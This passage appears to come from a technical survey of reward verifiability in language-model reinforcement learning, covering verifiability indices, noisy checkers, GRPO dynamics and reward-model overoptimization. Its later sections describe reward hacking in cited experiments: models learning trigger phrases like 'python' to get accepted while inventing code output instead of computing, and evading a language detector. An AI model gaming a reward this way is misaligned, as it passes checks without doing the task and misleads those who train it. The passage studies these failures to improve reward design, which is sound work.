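The remainder, 1 − R*, has two parts. The resolvable gap is uncertainty that more context could remove, such as a client's style guide. The subjective gap is uncertainty that no context can remove, because the right output depends on the reader's taste or culture. If the style guide would settle which of the two remaining outputs is right, the resolvable gap is 0.5 and the subjective gap is 0. If only taste can settle it, the values are the other way round. The two gaps define three classes of task:

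| Class | Resolvable gap | Subjective gap | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Zero | Zero | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Above zero | Zero | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with an ambiguous specification |
| Unverifiable | Any | Above zero | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Majumdar also argues that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate on an unverifiable task, because its only inputs are the prompt and the answer, and readers differ over which answers they accept.

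Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so Majumdar looks at where the scores of leading models level off, using the saturation index from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the margin of error, and it approaches 1 when the top five are too close to tell apart. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated. Question-answering benchmarks were split, with two of the more ambiguous ones levelling off well below a perfect score. Majumdar takes the writing results as a sign that some of the necessary context cannot be supplied.

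### What the ceiling leaves out

Scores can level off for other reasons. Across 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and a small test set. If the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 70%, their formula gives a saturation index of 0.76 (high) for a test with 100 questions and 0.07 (low) for one with 10,000. They also warn that models can cluster at a low score until a new kind of model does better, and that faulty tests can lower scores by rejecting correct answers. Their formula is meant for accuracy-like scores, and they say that judges' ratings, a common way to score writing, need a different estimate of uncertainty. Low, tightly clustered writing scores could therefore reflect a strict judge or too few prompts as easily as a limit set by taste.

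Agreement data can't measure the subjective gap either, because carelessness and missing context lower agreement just as differences in taste do. The gap also depends on which answer is the target, whereas agreement is about whether an answer is acceptable. When people are asked to name a Dutch soccer player, their choices depend partly on taste, but anyone with a list of players can check their answers. Majumdar handles the same difficulty in code by counting all programs that pass the same tests as one output. This works, but someone has to write the tests first, so a developer can't use the ceiling to find out whether a good check exists.

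Forecasts don't fit the scheme well. No information available today settles tomorrow's temperature, so more context can't produce full agreement. But the temperature isn't a matter of taste, and a thermometer reading will settle it tomorrow. A forecasting task can therefore have a low ceiling and still provide an accurate reward.

The formula leaves out cost and delay. A competition problem determines its answer, so R* is 1, but according to the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability*, checking a solution without the answer key is almost as hard as producing one. Majumdar leaves the pricing of verification to future work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verification as depending on how long feedback takes, the checker's experience and the expert's wage. A venture capitalist may need little time to judge an investment but remains responsible for the outcome for years,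 which can make the effective cost prohibitive. The model puts cost and delay on one scale, although paying more doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner.

### A profile of three tasks

The alternative is to keep the five numbers separate. In the table below, "measured" figures come from studies, and "illustrative" ones are plausible values chosen to complete the table.

| Index | Competition mathematics with an answer key | Next-day forecast | Long research report |
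|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nearly 100% (illustrative) | 96%, program with expert (measured) | 55% to 71%, expert with expert (measured) |
| Expert–novice gap | Almost none (illustrative) | Small once the outcome is public (illustrative) | No figure for lay readers |
| Cost ratio | Below 0.01 (illustrative) | Below 0.1 (illustrative) | About 8 (checking cost measured, production cost illustrative) |
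| Resolution delay | Seconds (illustrative) | About one day (measured) | Under an hour for a verdict (measured), but no later outcome |
| Resolved fraction | 100% (illustrative) | 64% on schedule (measured) | Does not apply |

The values in the mathematics column depend on the answer key. Without it, the cost ratio would rise towards 1, and novices could no longer judge answers as well as experts.

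In the forecast column, the delay and the resolved fraction come from *FutureWorld*, and the 96% is how often Bosse and colleagues' automatic resolver matched an expert. Their questions didn't all resolve overnight, so the 96% may not apply exactly to *FutureWorld*'s questions.

For research reports, the 71% comes from Lv and colleagues, whose experts could not declare ties. The 55% comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which five annotators with graduate degrees ranked reports on computer science questions, three at a time, with ties allowed. Ranking each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes at an average of $31 an hour, or about $8 per report. If a model can write a report for $1, the cost ratio is about 8.

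An automated judge can replace much of this labour, but the one in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used roughly two million tokens to evaluate each report against criteria that people had reviewed. It matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. It missed all seven pairs that people had called ties, and it did worst at judging which report had the better evidence, where it matched people only 58.75% of the time. Verdicts on reports arrive quickly but are expensive and often disputed, and no later event shows which report was better.

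### When the indices conflict

People who aren't qualified to judge a task can still agree very closely, as the novices did when they all followed the same faulty rule. The task would then look almost perfectly verifiable if agreement were the only measure, but the expert–novice gap would reveal the problem.

More expertise can also lower agreement. Hwang and colleagues compared an AI judge with experts who chose questions near their field and with experts who wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. The AI judge matched the first group's overall preferences 65.0% of the time and the second group's 57.3%, but with only 60 and 75 comparisons, this difference could be chance. A follow-up in which the experts reviewed 151 disagreements with the AI judge about whether passages were relevant gives clearer evidence. The first group adopted the AI judge's view more often, while the second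 group tended to call the disagreements subjective. A developer who chose judges for their agreement with the AI might end up with the less knowledgeable group.

A task can score very well on four of the five indices but badly on delay. For example, whether a company still exists in 2036 will be objective, quick to look up, and as easy for a novice to check as for an expert, but a developer training a model this year can't use the answer.

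### Averaging compared with taking the worst value

Suppose a developer converts each index to a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is best. The question about 2036 gets 9 on four indices and 1 on delay, for an average of 7.4. Another task gets 7 on all five. Averaging ranks the question above the other task even though its delay makes it unusable. Ranking by the worst score puts it below.

Published attempts to score whole occupations have mostly used averages. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2018 measure, *Suitability for machine learning*, that combined 23 equally weighted factors, including the speed and stakes of a task's outputs. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) instead applies two rubrics to 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. One rubric concerns execution, and the other concerns whether a leading model could do the task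 to a professional standard.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to measuring verifiability. It used a language model to score 17,951 O\*NET tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a physical body, 43.9% of those scored, got zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how anyone could verify the result, how often feedback arrives and how easily a computer could simulate the setting. Each task's score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0–100. Data entry keyers scored highest of 894 occupations, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Verification had the second-lowest average rating of the eight dimensions, at 5.2.

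Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than the reverse. This argument better supports using a task's lowest score as its overall score. Under their formula, a task with 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5, well above the average for data entry keyers. They let a single obstacle determine the overall score only for physical tasks, which they score zero.

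The choice may matter less than this example suggests, because the eight scores mostly rise and fall together, and a single factor explains 69% of their variation. The underlying properties of tasks may really be this closely related, or the scores may be correlated because one model produces all eight in a single response, where its overall assessment of a task could affect each score. Two other models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, but they used the same rubric, and the many zeros for physical tasks make agreement easier. The scores are still only a model's ratings of short task descriptions, since nobody measured agreement, cost or delay on the tasks themselves.

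Taking the worst score requires deciding how many days of delay are as bad as a kappa of 0.4, and a different conversion can change which index is worst. Random error also lowers the result. If five indices all have a true score of 7 and each measurement has a standard error of 1, the lowest measured score will average about 5.8.

A more practical rule is to compare each index with what the project can tolerate. A laboratory may accept a cost ratio of 8 but not a delay of a year. It should then ask whether it can improve the failing index, for instance by paying for more reviewers or by training on past events. Developers can also combine some indices. With 64% of forecasts resolving on schedule, a developer needs about 1.6 questions for each usable outcome, so the cost per usable outcome is about 1.6 times the cost per question.

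### Raising a number without improving the check

A developer can improve any of these numbers without checking answers better. Leaving out the questions that failed to resolve on time would raise *FutureWorld*'s resolved fraction from 64% to 100%. Asking whether a company's share price will rise tomorrow instead of whether the company will survive ten years cuts the delay to a day, but that is a different question. The cost ratio falls if production becomes more expensive.

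Agreement is especially easy to raise. When Hwang and colleagues restricted their data to one strong and one weak system, agreement between experts rose from 55.0% to 73.1%. They also report that agreement on the full data would rise from 55.0% to 82.9% with half credit for cases where one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. That figure can't be right as described, because half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. It would fit full credit for those cases, and half credit would then give about 69%. Either way, the scoring rule raises agreement without any change in the experts' judgments.

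Narrow questions also raise agreement. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two raters choosing the better of two reports had a kappa of 0.466, while two raters making self-contained judgments about images had a weighted kappa of 0.887. Weighted and unweighted kappas aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern matches the earlier contrast between *GDPval*'s overall preferences and MKA's precise criteria.

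If a rubric is too narrow, judges can agree on something beside the point. If the only criterion is "cites at least ten sources", judges will agree almost perfectly, and a report with ten irrelevant citations will pass. Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme case with an AI judge that scored how fully each report covered the necessary points. Among experts working near their field, these scores matched the experts' own ratings of coverage in 58.3% of comparisons, but matched their overall preferences in only 25.0%, with no correlation. The sample was small, and the match with overall preferences was 47.3% in a larger one, so coverage probably matters somewhat. Still, a developer who reported only the 58.3% would be reporting how well the judge assesses coverage, which is a poor guide to which report experts prefer.

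Developers can test for this by deliberately changing the quality of answers and seeing whether the check detects the change. Wu and colleagues made 40 reports better, 40 worse and 40 different but equally good, and people confirmed the changes. The method that had matched 86.25% of human preferences identified 80% of the improvements but only 47.5% of the degradations, even with its threshold for ties tuned on the same reports. Adding checks of the cited sources had not changed its agreement with human preferences. Source checks may rarely change which of two reports wins, or people may choose between reports without noticing unsupported claims. In the second case, a judge could match their preferences perfectly and still reward such claims.

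## How random errors in the reward affect training

An index of verifiability is useful to a trainer only if it predicts how the reward will affect the model. Random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit, are the simplest case. A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on other features such as its wording or length.

Two numbers describe a checker of this kind, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Youden's J, the divisor in the surrogate scoring rules, combines them:

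J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − FNR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

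### Why accuracy is a poor substitute for J

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a set of hard problems are right, and a checker accepts 5% of answers at random. It correctly accepts 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of all answers and correctly rejects 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so it is 90.5% accurate even though its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right.

| Checker | Share of answers that are right | Accuracy | Kappa with the truth | J |
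|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5% at random | 5% | 90.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Accuracy ranks both useless checkers above the good one. Kappa doesn't make this mistake, because all of the useless checkers' agreement with the truth is what chance would produce. If π is the share of answers that are right and a is the share the checker accepts, then

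κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − a) + a(1 − π)]

Kappa and J therefore always have the same sign. But kappa is lower when one label dominates, as the last two rows show, so a good checker can have a low kappa on a hard task.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect training with GRPO. Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the model gives it a bad answer. A good answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a bad one with probability FPR. On average, good answers therefore earn J more than bad ones, and the average reward over all answers is

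q = (1 − FNR) − Jp

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the mean doesn't change J, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers, but dividing by σ turns it into J/σ. For rewards of 0 or 1, σ is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of rewards equal to 1.

The next step is to find how this difference in advantage changes p. Let one adjustable number, z, stand for the model's tendency to answer badly, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each bad answer moves z by its advantage times (1 − p), and each good answer moves z by its advantage times −p. Since bad answers make up a share p of the total and good ones 1 − p, the average push on z is

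p(1 − p) × (average advantage of bad answers − average advantage of good answers) = −p(1 − p)J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying by this factor and by the learning rate, η, gives the speed at which p changes over training time t:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

As long as the model gives both good and bad answers, everything in this formula except J and the minus sign is positive. If J is above 0, bad answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is below 0, they become more common until no good answers remain. At exactly 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and it drifts only because each group is a random sample. Rad and colleagues call this change at 0 a phase transition. A model that never answers a prompt correctly has a p of 1 and learns nothing from that prompt, even with a perfect checker.

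When J is positive, the equation predicts that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. If both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5, and a model that is right half the time learns half as fast. But the equation leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. With the penalty, p settles where the pull towards the reference copy balances the push from the reward. A smaller J weakens that push, so more bad answers remain however long training lasts.

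### Training with J above and below zero

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems without the penalty. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some verdicts at random. The table shows how often the model solved new problems on the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
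|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts, but the speed fits less well. At J = −0.1, the predicted initial push is about 30% as strong as in the 14.6% row, yet the model lost 12.6 points, compared with a gain of 1.8 points in that row. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have grown too long and hit the length limit. The training software gave truncated answers a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

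The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J doesn't determine everything. False positives did more harm than false negatives, and σ offers a likely reason. When most answers are wrong, false positives hand out many undeserved rewards, which raises σ and shrinks the advantages. At the untrained model's accuracy, the equation makes learning about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. (Rad and colleagues instead cite their result that p falls faster late in training when there are no false negatives, but this would favour the checker that did worse.)

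For a model that is right more than half the time, the equation instead predicts that false negatives slow learning more. This might explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that false negatives did more damage. The study also tested whether using more computation to sample more answers per prompt could make up for noise. The gap in accuracy persisted, and the benefit of extra samples shrank quickly. This is evidence against the idea that noise affects only the speed of learning, at least with the amounts of computation developers can afford. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to settle the question, and they take no position on where the noisy runs would have ended.

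Mild random noise may reduce the gain from training only slightly. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) flipped 10% of verdicts on GSM8K answers from a model with about a billion parameters. Two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from exact verdicts. Using the same noisy checker to select answers instead of to train the model lost 43% of the attainable gain. A checker can be good enough for training but too noisy for selecting answers, because training averages errors over thousands of verdicts, while a wrong verdict during selection directly affects which answer the user gets.

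### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested more combinations of error rates. They trained on 374 problems and evaluated on 90 from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no properly marked block of code. Most experiments used Qwen3 8B, and others used GLM4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

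The table gives Qwen3 8B's best score during each run, using correct test results. With a clean reward, the best score averaged 0.900.

| FNR | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
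| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score of 0.781 in the last cell seems to contradict the theory. J is 0 there, so the model should have learned nothing and scored about 0.487, as it did before training.

The explanation is probably the format penalty, which Plesner and colleagues left unchanged when they corrupted the test results. With both error rates at 50%, any answer with a code block earns 0.5 on average, whether or not the code works, and an answer without one still earns −0.25, so the model can learn to produce a code block. Early in training, many answers ran out of tokens before they were finished, so learning this could raise the score a lot. Suppose 30% of the untrained model's answers lacked a code block and the rest scored 0.80. The average would be 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.485, and learning the format alone would raise it to 0.80. These shares are invented,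 and the published records aren't enough to separate gains in formatting from gains in programming. But the example shows that a model could score near 0.78 without learning anything about correct code.

The grid also applied errors to whole groups of 16 answers rather than to individual answers. For each group, one random draw decided whether to introduce false negatives, and another decided whether to introduce false positives. If both were introduced, every test result was reversed. If only one was, every answer got the same reward, so the model couldn't learn from that group which answers were better. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chances of these outcomes, so the grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Cells with swapped rates should differ only by chance, and they differ by up to 0.026. Since each cell is essentially one run, smaller differences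 elsewhere in the grid mean little.

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues used one draw per group, which either reversed every test result or left them all unchanged. At a 50% error rate, J is again 0, but the best score averaged only 0.599 over four runs. One likely reason for the difference from 0.781 is that the grid's two draws often made all programs in a group score the same, so the format penalty stood out more.

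At lower error rates, the main experiment supports the claim in the paper's title. Late in training, scores were within one percentage point of the clean baseline at error rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40%, the best score was about eight points lower.

Reversing a whole group's results is a relatively mild error, because the model usually trains on the correct ranking and only occasionally on a reversed one. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they reversed the results of 10% of individual answers. GLM4 9B showed a similar gap. J is 0.8 for both kinds of error, so a developer also needs to know whether errors affect answers individually or in groups.

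Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *The climb carves wisdom deeper than the summit* (2025) that flipped the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

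### Tests that are weak on some tasks

A wrong program that passes a weak test suite once will pass it every time, so the errors of real test suites aren't random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied how such errors affect training, in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and analyses. Three small models, one each from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, trained on 250 MBPP problems. One version of each model earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem.

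After 400 updates, the Qwen model trained on the weak tests had earned 8.37 points more reward but was only 0.20 points worse on new problems. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, within the registered margin of 1.5. About 15% of the programs the weak tests rewarded were wrong, and this share hardly changed during training. An 800-update run with the other two model families also showed no growth in this share, although a modest rise in the Llama model could have gone undetected.

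This fits the theory. A test suite that accepts every correct program has a J of at least 0, and J is 0 only if the suite also accepts every wrong program. Weak tests therefore waste some of the training, but on average they don't push the model towards wrong programs.

The share of wrong rewards varies widely between problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. On the 77 problems where Qwen's sample contained any such programs, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were wrong by the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The correlation between the early estimate and the later share of wrong rewards was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded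 programs.

The larger tests also had faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger tests had rejected for the Qwen model and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Some of the rest were correct programs that failed for reasons such as a defective test or a time limit. The 45.9% figure therefore overestimates real bugs, but the gap between it and 2.1% is too large for that alone to explain. Zhang concludes that a reward shouldn't be checked at the level of averages. A high overall J for a test suite doesn't show a developer which problems need better tests.

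### Studies that found more damage

In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) treat noise as something developers need to correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise in this work lowered final accuracy and damaged abilities outside the training task. One Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the noise depended on answer formatting, so it wasn't random in the sense used here, and the tasks were in mathematics rather than programming.

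One of the corrections proposed by Cai and colleagues has the same form as the surrogate scoring rules. It replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / J

With the language-model verifier described earlier, the correction would give an accepted answer a reward of about 1.32 and a rejected one about −0.67. It subtracts one number from every reward and divides the result by another, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel both steps, leaving the advantages unchanged. Developers must therefore apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

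*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) takes a similar approach and estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled answers. Without the correction, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this loss to a set-up with a penalty for drifting from the reference copy but no cap on how far an update could move the model. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 points. The theory predicts that noise will lower the final accuracy when the drift penalty is used.

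*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) presents the strongest objection to the idea that training tolerates noise. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had used the same data and found little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained entirely on wrong references scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct references, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even with 10% wrong references, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

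A wrong reference answer can make J negative for a question, while random flips at a rate below 50% leave J positive for every question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, makes one particular mistake 20% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 20%. If the answer key contains that particular mistake, the checker accepts none of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 and training makes the mistake more common. If half the questions have keys like this and the rest have correct keys, the overall J is 0.25, and someone who looked only at that figure would wrongly expect the model to improve on every question.

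The training reward does not show this. Zhu and Kang's model received 149% more reward with the wrong references than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

Human errors also hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Cai and colleagues' other correction, which uses only the false negative rate, didn't reliably help on BIRD. It also failed on the mathematics problems, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true share of wrong reference answers. A single error rate for the whole dataset doesn't show which reference answers are wrong, so developers have to find and correct them.

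## How systematic errors lead to overoptimization

Random errors keep the same rate throughout training. Systematic errors depend on how an answer is written as well as on whether it is right, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. The error rate then changes as the model does, so a rate measured before training can be badly wrong later.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also any answer that contains a certain phrase. On a hard question, a model is right 0.1% of the time, gives a wrong answer with the phrase 1% of the time, and gives some other wrong answer the rest of the time. The false positive rate is 1%, and Youden's J is 0.99. If training makes all accepted answers more common in the same proportion until the model gives no others, 91% of its answers will be wrong ones with the phrase. The checker will then accept every wrong answer the model gives, so its false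 positive rate will be 100%.

On an easier question that the model first gets right 40% of the time, the same process ends with 98% right answers. The false positive rate is again 100%, because the few remaining wrong answers all contain the phrase. A high rate late in training therefore does not always indicate harm. But the calculation leaves out that the phrase earns a reward on every question, whereas each question needs its own right answer, so the habit of using the phrase can spread quickly from one question to the rest.

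### A law for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a model optimizes against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They scored the results with the gold model.

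They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors erode it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gain would vanish at d = 4, a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1).

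Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

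Random noise can't explain the falling gold score. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average. When the noise and the quality have equal variance, each extra point of score means half a point more quality on average. More noise shrinks this gain but never makes it negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become very long.

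The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person. If people tend to prefer answers that only look good, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers too highly, and the experiment will treat the scores as true quality. The researchers also warn that the law may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

Later work extended the law to other training methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M. They proved that under simplified assumptions the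 best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted practically as well as √log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact form. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only 40%. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to make a reward model safe for longer training. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have yet to test the law by training a model.

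The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found is not inevitable. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Even a small movement away from the original model can be harmful, however, if an exploitable error is close by. The outcome depends on both how far the model moves and which answers the verifier misjudges.

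### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. They knew every correct answer, so they could track the true accuracy and the checker's error rates throughout training.

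The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on the first attempt.

| Checker | Qwen3 | OLMo3 | Training outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
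| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delayed run, accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to the ideal. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse it falls. The "delay" label is too favorable for OLMo3 with random rejections, which finished 13.5 points below the ideal. OLMo3 did much better when the checker rejected a particular format, because a model can learn to avoid a format but not random rejections.

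With the checker that accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had few differences to learn from and progress stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting an approximately right answer still requires most of the right arithmetic.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models learned the behaviour that went with each word. They mostly put "Certainly" in front of correct working, but with "python" they wrote something resembling computer code and made up its output instead of doing the sum. Training could collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low.

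The same flaw was harmless for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training. Its run looked like one with a perfect checker. The damage from a systematic error therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier.

### Why a checker with more errors can do less harm

Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage to predict which triggers are dangerous. They calculate each answer's GRPO advantage using the true verdicts, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern. Suppose two of four answers are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A pattern found only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of +1, a pattern found only in the wrong answers has −1, and a pattern found in one right and one wrong answer has 0.

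They then trained OLMo3 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the results:

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Share of initial answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
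| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse because the checker rewarded behaviour that accompanied wrong answers. With "reason step by", the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage mostly disappeared, since correct answers without them also earned rewards. Phrases with a positive advantage became more common along with correct working and usually led to a plateau.

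The checker that accepted "Let me verify" almost certainly started with more false positives than the one that accepted "add the first", because the phrase was slightly more common and more concentrated in wrong answers, yet it did less harm. In another example, the researchers accepted approximate answers, but only with errors on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but accuracy ended up lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo3. A one-sided range probably teaches a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

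Models could still learn when false negatives were nearly universal. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every right answer. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector, and both then learned arithmetic after a delay.

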